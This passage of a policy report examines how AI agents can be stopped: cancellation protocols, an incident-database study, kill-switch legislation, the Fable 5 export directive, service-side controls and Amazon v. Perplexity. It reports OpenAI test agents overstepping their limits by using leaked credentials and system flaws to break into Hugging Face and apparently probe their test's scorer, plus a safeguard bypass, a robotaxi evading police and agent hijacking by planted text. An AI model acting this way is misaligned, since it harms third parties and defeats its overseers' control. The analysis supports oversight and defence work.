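Majid makes a similar distinction for a single action. If the withdrawal arrives before the organisation's program sends a payment, the program sends nothing. If the program has already sent the payment but gets no reply, it records the outcome as unknown instead of failed, so that nobody repeats the payment. Majid also warns that a time limit on a program's permission cannot replace a check at the moment of sending. Without that check, a program that stalled for ten minutes might resume and send an old request.

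### Seventeen scenarios on local programs

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol in 17 scenarios, and all 17 ended as they had specified. In the most informative scenarios, a service received the same late action under different controls. When the tester only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the service then accepted the late action. When the tester also retired the root authority but installed no barrier, the service still accepted it. With a barrier in place, the service refused the action, including after a restart. It also refused when a program that had started before the retirement tried to act on outdated information.

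In another test, Zhu and Wang altered records of these runs and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering. A checking program, written separately from the main system, still rejected all 44 altered records because the events in them did not make sense.

The scenarios support the claim that the barrier, not the cancellation, stops a late action, but they are weak evidence about real deployments. The services were local stand-ins rather than real mail providers, banks or travel agents, and the actions were entries in a file. Zhu and Wang wrote the system, the scenarios, the expected results and the corrupted records, so the tests cover only problems they had thought of. Even if the 17 scenarios had been a random sample of real shutdowns, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Zhu and Wang make no claim about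 how the protocol performs with deployed services.

They also prove that the protocol never returns a false "quiescent" result, provided that nine assumptions hold. For example, the list of services must be complete, every relevant action must pass through a working barrier, and the services must record every message between them. A company may be able to check this for its own systems, but in the meeting example the software company would need the same assurances from the mail provider, the hotel, the bank, the travel company and the airline.

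### Services that cannot be certified as stopped

Suppose the hotel takes bookings only through a form on its website. The software company cannot ask which of the agent's requests are still open (a query, in Zhu and Wang's terms) or tell the hotel to refuse everything under a particular grant (a barrier). The hotel also sets no time after which an old request lapses (an expiry).

The hotel may have discarded the agent's last request, or it may have left it for the night manager to process tomorrow. The software company would see the same thing in both cases, so no method based on what it can see could distinguish them. One such service makes the result for the whole task "indeterminate", unless somebody finds work that is definitely still live, in which case the result is "not quiescent". Better software at the company cannot change that, because the missing evidence is at the hotel. The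 company can limit its financial loss by asking its bank to refuse further charges from the hotel, but the hotel may still book five rooms in the company's name.

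## Who may order an agent stopped, and on what evidence

The office manager can stop the meeting agent at any time because it works for her. Others may also want it stopped, such as a hotel that sees the agent reserving every room, an invitee who receives a suspicious message, or a government that decides the agent's language model is dangerous. Each has seen only part of what the agent did, and it is unclear whether any of them may order it stopped.

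Perez, a law professor, divides the problem of stopping an agent into four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. All four have fairly settled answers for older technologies. He objects to the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping an agent sound like only an engineering problem.

| Question | Escalator | Californian oil refinery | Meeting agent |
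|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The stairs, at once | The process, in a set order | The software company's program, but not bookings that others already hold |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Any employee may recommend a shutdown; the operator in charge may order one | The office manager and the software company; for anyone else it is unclear |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | A process safety hazard | No agreed standard |
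| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | The employee's and the trained operator's | Divided among the firm, the software company and the services |

Clear rules about who may stop an agent, and on what evidence, do not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

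If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Continuing is safer than stopping in a tunnel, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage on the London Underground pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The meeting agent's deployer could also separate the right to raise an alarm from the power to stop the agent. Anyone who hears from the agent could report a problem and get an acknowledgement, while the software company decides whether to pause it.

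### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 that he had used to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

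In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops themselves, as when Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay in 2016. Agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off built into the system.

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop was available because of a gap that Perez classified as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. An example of a legal or institutional gap is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and influenced bail and sentencing in the United States. Critics documented its errors for years, but no institution existed to suspend it. A technical example is a Tesla on Autopilot that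 drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which in Perez's study include self-driving cars and patrolling robots.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
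| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

The finding that law is the main gap therefore mostly concerns deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring. The agentic row also provides little evidence about software such as the meeting agent. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, 6 involved software agents and 1 involved another system. A scaffold can stop a software agent by blocking its next action, without the better sensors that a car may need to stop in time.

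Perez's figures also imply that inaction was a more common failure in the agentic incidents than a lack of authority or technology, though Perez does not emphasise this. Of the 120 incidents, 38 ended in a stop and 82 did not. Authority or technology was missing in 35 of those 82. In the other 47, a stop was available and nobody used it.

### How reliable the classification is

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.47), on what stopped the system in 80% (0.46), and on whether a stop was feasible in 60% (0.32). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still low, and the split between legal and technical gaps depends on whether a stop was feasible. Perez has no agreement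 figure for the split itself. He also re-examined 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

His coding conventions also affect the results. He counted harmful AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, although he acknowledged in his coding instructions that screening it reliably is not technically feasible. Someone who gave that problem more weight would move many cases to the technical column. The convention mainly affects informational, economic and societal harms, which account for 493 of the 506 legal gaps.

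Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is over. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one ran into a small child in 2016, and Perez recorded no stop. On the other hand, resolving disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%. The database also misses many successes, because a company that halts an agent before anyone suffers has little reason to report it. The 80% figure therefore describes publicised failures, not how often people fail to stop AI in general.

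Resistance to being stopped appears in two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither incident shows that a system was trying to stay on. But the data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, so the count may already understate the problem.

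### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Voluntary frameworks may recommend an off switch, but only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. These are the EU's AI Act, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese measures and a California statute. The California statute, which is only loosely about danger, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

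Of the seven, only the EU's Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The EU's Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In the meeting example, the software company is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

| Provision | Who acts | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
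| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a stop button or similar procedure for the deployer's overseer | Not specified | A high-risk system |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend use | It has reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Its own use of a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission may require the provider to act | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | A general-purpose model's availability on the market |
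| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | An intelligent information service |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies may also require suspension or recall | A serious incident | The system |

In EU law, the stop button and the power to give orders are not connected. Article 14 makes the provider build the button, but no public authority may press it or order anyone else to. Article 93 lets the Commission give orders about a model, but not about a particular agent, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The meeting agent would probably not count as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions. That leaves withdrawing its underlying model, which would be a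 very heavy response to one hijacked agent because it would also affect every other product built on that model.

The high-risk provisions, including Articles 14 and 26, are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

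In Korea, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that has not built one. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. A newer Korean act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

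Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete. It imposes duties on companies and gives agencies powers they can use without waiting for a company to fail. Still, none of the forty instruments specifies the order in which to stop the parts of a system, and none fully explains what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Perez lists six places where an agent could be stopped: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and no instrument in force addresses the servers, chips or power supply. A regulator that wanted to halt the meeting agent's program at its cloud provider would therefore have to rely on some other law.

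### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system. California came close in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down a model and any derivatives they controlled.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*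 (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

The bill sets high thresholds. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the revenue test applies to each system separately, as this wording suggests, a newly released model would not meet it. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or ten times as much if they ignored an emergency order.

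The bill might not have covered the event that brought it attention, the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Exempting tests makes sense while they stay contained, since a test may be meant to provoke bad behaviour, but it makes little sense once the agents have reached someone else's computers.

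According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have let a public authority intervene in a running system. The bill distinguishes between stopping a model from producing output, ending access, suspending one pattern of use, and shutting the system down. It does not set an order for applying these measures. It would also preserve the model and its records, which investigators would need.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January; otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas. One of its sponsors published an outline on 19 November for a revision that would keep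 stricter state laws, but the revised text had not yet appeared. Lieu was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Such rules could provide evidence for stopping an agent, but they do not establish who may order it stopped.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent a letter barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

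Anthropic could cut off its models within hours because they ran on servers under its control, but it could not do so selectively, so a partial order led to a worldwide stop. If the meeting agent had used Fable 5, it would have lost its model partway through the job, and the Commerce Department would not have known that two people had invitations and three did not.

The department's authority was uncertain. It used a procedure for telling a company that a particular export needs a licence, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but applied to all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal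 basis plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. A customer sued on 23 June. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The evidence was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the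 same flaws. It later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit. That is a strong argument if correct, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

It was also unclear who should decide. Amazon had found the problem, but it was a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Anthropic knew the model best and had the most to lose. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. War on the Rocks argued that the failure was the lack of a trusted process to test the claim and choose a proportionate remedy. That is persuasive, because an independent team could have tried the bypass on several models within days and told both sides whether Fable 5 added anything to what the other models could do.

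IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the directive was a safety intervention carried out with the wrong legal tool. The remedy supports this reading, since the directive did not mention American criminals, and a faulty safeguard is just as dangerous when they exploit it.

### How service resumed

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. On 30 June, after evaluating the remaining risk, it lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

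Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so users still faced some disruption after service resumed. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would rate a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute, though a government would be unwise to let companies score bypasses of their own models.

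Perez thinks AI law almost entirely neglects the staged return, and compares it with aviation. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after publishing the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter without specifics and had to work out what the government wanted it to fix.

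A deployer needs similar conditions for restarting an agent. After a hijacking, the software company might have to show that it has replaced the agent's credentials, that the planted text no longer hijacks the agent, and that someone outside the team that built the agent has checked both. If the company writes these conditions before an incident, it will be less tempted to restart the agent just because customers are complaining.

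### Too many stops or too few

A wrongful stop can cause damage that lasts after the stop is lifted. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the department then issued another order with much the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

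A stop can also cause a disaster. In Quebec in 2013, firefighters responding to a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people.

People often fail to stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet Perez cites research in which they did so only about 3% of the time. An order to stop is not enough if the person at the controls expects no bad consequences from continuing.

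The evidence required should depend on the kind of stop, because some stops cost more than others. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing harm, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *W* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *W*, or equivalently if *p* > *W*/*H*. Suppose that a hijacked meeting agent could waste 2,500 euros. If pausing it for an hour costs the firm 20 euros, the pause is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 0.8%. If cancelling the whole meeting costs 1,000 euros, cancelling is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 40%.

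In June, the two sides disagreed about both *p* and *H*, so the calculation would not have settled their dispute. It does support starting with a short, narrow measure when evidence is weak and requiring better evidence to extend it. But narrow measures need preparation. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality when the order arrived, and a deployer that cannot pause one customer's agent may have to pause every customer's.

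### Perez's proposals

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where it can be stopped, and a public power to order emergency interruptions at the level of infrastructure, such as servers and chips. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Because some stops will fail, he also calls for backup channels and for plans to contain and repair the damage.

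A government could abuse such powers. Anthropic was already in court with the same administration over a different matter, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June directive. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory approval regime that a presidential order had just ruled out. These are good reasons to distrust an open-ended power, but they also weaken the case for having no AI-specific law on stop orders, since the government acted anyway, using export law. A statute could require written reasons, an early expiry date and quick court review. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts".

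TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more practical worry for businesses, that an order to shut down a model under the AI Kill Switch Act would also interrupt companies that had done nothing wrong. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A law could go further and require the authority to try suspending one customer or one pattern of use first, unless the danger is too urgent.

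Attackers can target stop mechanisms. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. A single channel that could halt millions of agents would also attract attackers. This risk is a reason for separate controls at different companies, which Perez also favours, and for strict authentication of each order.

Emergency powers over infrastructure are the hardest of his proposals to justify for ordinary agents. A cloud company seldom knows what a customer's agent is doing, its machines may serve many other customers, and somebody could restart the agent elsewhere. These powers make more sense as a last resort, when the harm is severe and the deployer cannot or will not act. The proposal on access to evidence has better support, since the June dispute lasted more than two weeks largely because there was no agreed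 way to test one claim.

Even with good laws, the first party able to act may be the one under attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion in July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took another four days to trace them to its own test. Until then, no regulator could have ordered the right company to stop its agents, because nobody knew which company it was.

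## What external services can enforce

The hotel, the bank and the airline in the meeting example can each refuse to serve the agent, whoever runs it and whatever its instructions are. The agent cannot pay a deposit, for example, unless the bank makes the payment. The service is often the only party that can enforce a limit at the moment of action, because the software company may be careless, the user may be the one doing harm, and a regulator may not hear of the problem until weeks later. However, each service sees only the requests that reach it.

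A service has five main ways to act on an agent's request:

| Means | In the meeting example | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand identification | The hotel takes group bookings only from agents that sign their requests | Disguise the agent as a person using a browser |
| Limit rates | The hotel accepts no more than five rooms a day from one customer | Open many accounts |
| Require a person's confirmation | The bank asks the office manager to approve the deposit in its phone app | Give the agent control of the phone, or trick her into approving |
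| Refuse | The airline rejects the booking | Try another airline |
| Report to the deployer | The mail provider tells the software company that its agent is writing to strangers | Run an agent that has no deployer |

These measures work better in combination. A limit of five rooms per account does not stop a fraudster with 40 accounts from reserving 200 rooms. If the hotel ties the limit to a payer whose identity a bank has checked, the fraudster needs 40 willing people or 40 stolen identities. Confirmation is especially useful to a bank because it still works when an attacker has hijacked both the agent and the deployer's monitor. But the request has to reach the office manager by a route the agent cannot use, because a code sent to a mailbox the agent can read does not show that the manager approved anything.

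Services can also slow an agent down without refusing it. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, lets its customers challenge, delay or block an agent even after verifying its signature. A shop can hold an order for an hour before shipping it, which gives the deployer time to answer a query. Only reporting, which seems the weakest of the five measures, can lead to an agent being stopped everywhere, because a hijacked agent that the airline refuses can still write to the bank.

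### What it costs a shop to be strict

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders a month from agents and makes 5 euros on each honest one. Fifty are fraudulent, and each fraud does 100 euros of harm, of which the shop bears 30 and cardholders and banks bear 70. The shop is considering taking orders only from agents that can identify themselves. The checks would cost 1,000 euros a month and, optimistically, stop all 50 frauds, but 400 honest customers whose agents cannot identify themselves would buy elsewhere.

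| Monthly effect on the shop, in euros | It acts alone | It acts alone and is liable for the full harm | All shops act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the checks | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Lost sales | −2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Fraud losses avoided | +1,500 | +5,000 | +1,500 |
| Result | −1,500 | +2,000 | +500 |

A shop that acts alone loses 1,500 euros a month, although it saves other people up to 3,500. But if 40 of the 50 fraudsters order from a laxer shop instead, total harm falls by only 1,000 euros, which just covers the cost of the checks.

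The last column assumes that customers with unidentified agents have no laxer shop to use, so they change agents or order by hand. All the shops would then be better off, but an informal agreement between them would probably not hold. If nine out of ten such shops demanded identification, the tenth could pick up 3,600 honest orders from the others, worth 18,000 euros, along with 360 fraudulent ones that cost it 10,800, for a net gain of 7,200 euros.

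If the tenth shop were liable for the full 100 euros of each fraud, those 360 orders would cost it 36,000 euros, and it would have a strong reason to join the others. A legislature could impose such a rule, but payment networks may be quicker because every shop that takes their cards has already agreed to their terms. The networks made a similar change in October 2015, when American shops that could not read chip cards generally became liable for counterfeit-card fraud that banks had previously covered. But a shop facing the full loss might refuse every agent it does not recognise, including legitimate ones that people run at home.

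Common standards and large platforms make the checks cheaper. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies selling identity products for agents use incompatible formats for credentials and rely on different authorities to vouch for them. A shop might therefore need several products to recognise most of its visitors. If one platform did the checking for thousands of shops, agent makers would have a strong reason to support its system. Suppose this cut the shop's cost to 100 euros and left only 50 honest customers with unidentified agents. The shop would then gain 1,150 euros a month on its own, without any change in the law.

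### Who asks agents to identify themselves

More than half of all internet traffic is now non-human, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Cloudflare, which, like Akamai, sits between many websites and their visitors. Crawlers that collect training data still make up about two thirds of AI-driven traffic. But traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, Fortune (2026) reported, using figures from the security firm HUMAN. Such a large percentage suggests that there was very little agent traffic to begin with.

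Many websites already refuse agents, but mostly by checking a name that anyone can copy. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 of the most popular websites, changing only the name their program gave. When it gave the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses for visits on a user's behalf, 21% of sites refused it and another 5% sent a different page from the one a browser received. Only 0.5% refused it when it used the Firefox browser's name, and 5.7% refused it when it used the name of an unknown bot.

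An agent that admits to being an AI therefore does far worse than one that lies. Proof of identity helps a good deal. Chen and colleagues also sent requests through Anthropic's real Claude service, whose network addresses Anthropic publishes so that sites can check them. The real service received 77% of the pages that had refused an imitation using the same name. The tests only involved reading pages, so they don't measure how shops treat an agent at the checkout.

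Site owners seldom announce these refusals. Of the refusals that Chen and colleagues found for agents fetching pages for users, 88% did not appear in the site's robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell automated visitors what they may read. A few intermediaries set most of these refusals. In April 2026, Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding some categories, and found that 78% had a robots.txt file but only 4% used it to state their preferences about AI, according to Webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026).

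Signed identification, which is much harder to fake, is spreading first among intermediaries. Braincap's *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic* reports that by August 2026, Amazon's cloud service, Akamai, Vercel and Shopify had built in support for it, and Cloudflare recognised signatures from ChatGPT's agent and several others. Visa and Mastercard use the same method in their programmes for payments by agents. Each shop may still have to turn the check on, so built-in support doesn't guarantee use. Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare’s Agent Readiness Score* puts adoption at "almost zero" outside Cloudflare's own sites, but that figure counts websites that publish signing keys, which a shop doesn't need to do to check visitors' signatures.

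Individual sites have done little, while companies that serve thousands of sites, or that carry some of the losses from fraud, have acted first. This fits the example of the ten shops.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A service can sometimes stop agents without knowing whose they are. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did so in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI's internal tests attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve their test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

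According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, still without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents while investigating unusual activity that a monitoring tool had flagged inside its research systems on 19 July. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in an outside account, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion ended.

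OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, the same kind of alert had led its staff to a cybersecurity test, which they advised could continue. On 5 July, they took a compromised internal service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

At OpenAI's request, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, also investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, so it is an independent account of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI took so long to recognise them. Perez reports that the investigators concluded the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding the program that scored their test, and less at stealing the answers.

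A requirement to identify agents would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents were using real people's credentials, so Hugging Face's systems treated them as those people. OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach Hugging Face, so it would not have given them an identifier to use there. Hugging Face could have refused requests from every program that did not sign them, but this would have blocked many ordinary users, because few of the programs they use to download models and data sign their requests.

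One agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A service can search its public pages for its own credentials and cancel any it finds. This simpler measure might have helped more, and it also works against human thieves.

Better identification could have shortened the week of uncertainty. The evidence already included the name of OpenAI's server, but attackers often send traffic through other people's machines, so the name alone did not establish who was responsible. A signed record of which organisation's test had sent each request would have been much clearer. An agreed contact at each AI company, with staff able to compare reported evidence with their own logs, would also have helped. The delay mattered because Hugging Face could protect only itself. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, agents in another test used material left over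 from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Hugging Face plainly had a right to shut out intruders, but it is less clear whether a service may exclude an agent sent by its own customer. The main American case on this question is a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The customer's browser carries out each step and is the only program that contacts Amazon.

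Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a name that Amazon could recognise and block. In October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of intruding covertly into the store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

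Amazon has argued publicly that agents that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision on whether to take part. It compares them with food-delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. It also says that Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience. In court, Amazon argued that Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does on a site because Perplexity's servers direct it there.

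Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user differs from a crawler or scraper, and that Amazon was in effect denying people the right to hire an assistant, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing customers advertisements and sponsored results. On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address, and argued that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

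In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, overturned it. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an AI browser. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case has gone back to the district court.

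Earlier cases supported different outcomes. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that users had given their Facebook passwords. Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent, and the company broke the hacking law by continuing after a warning letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). That precedent seemed to favor Amazon. But in 2022 a court refused to apply the law to a BrandTotal browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but the Ninth Circuit thought the two cases were alike in the relevant respect because in neither did the company's servers contact the website directly.

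The best-known scraping case, hiQ v. LinkedIn, shows the risk of reading too much into such victories. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available profiles was not access "without authorization". But later that year the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

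So a service may still exclude a user's agent, at least for now. The August ruling does not require Amazon to admit the Assistant or forbid Amazon from blocking it by technical means. Ropes & Gray note that a footnote in the ruling confirms Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. On these facts, Amazon can no longer use hacking law against Perplexity, the agent's maker, but other claims, such as in tort, remain possible.

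That puts more of the risk on customers. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the people who use Comet. Amazon could also close their accounts without going to court. Goldman worries that people could face serious legal trouble merely for not checking whether each website allowed their software.

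The ruling also depends heavily on how Comet works. The meeting agent runs on the software company's own servers, which contact the hotel directly, so a court might treat it more like Power Ventures. If the same agent ran inside the office manager's browser, the software company would have a stronger defence. Ropes & Gray advise AI companies that browser-based designs are less likely to raise problems under the hacking law. That is a reasonable reading of a criminal statute, but it unfortunately favours the design that makes it hardest for a service to tell the agent from the customer.

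### Excluding competitors

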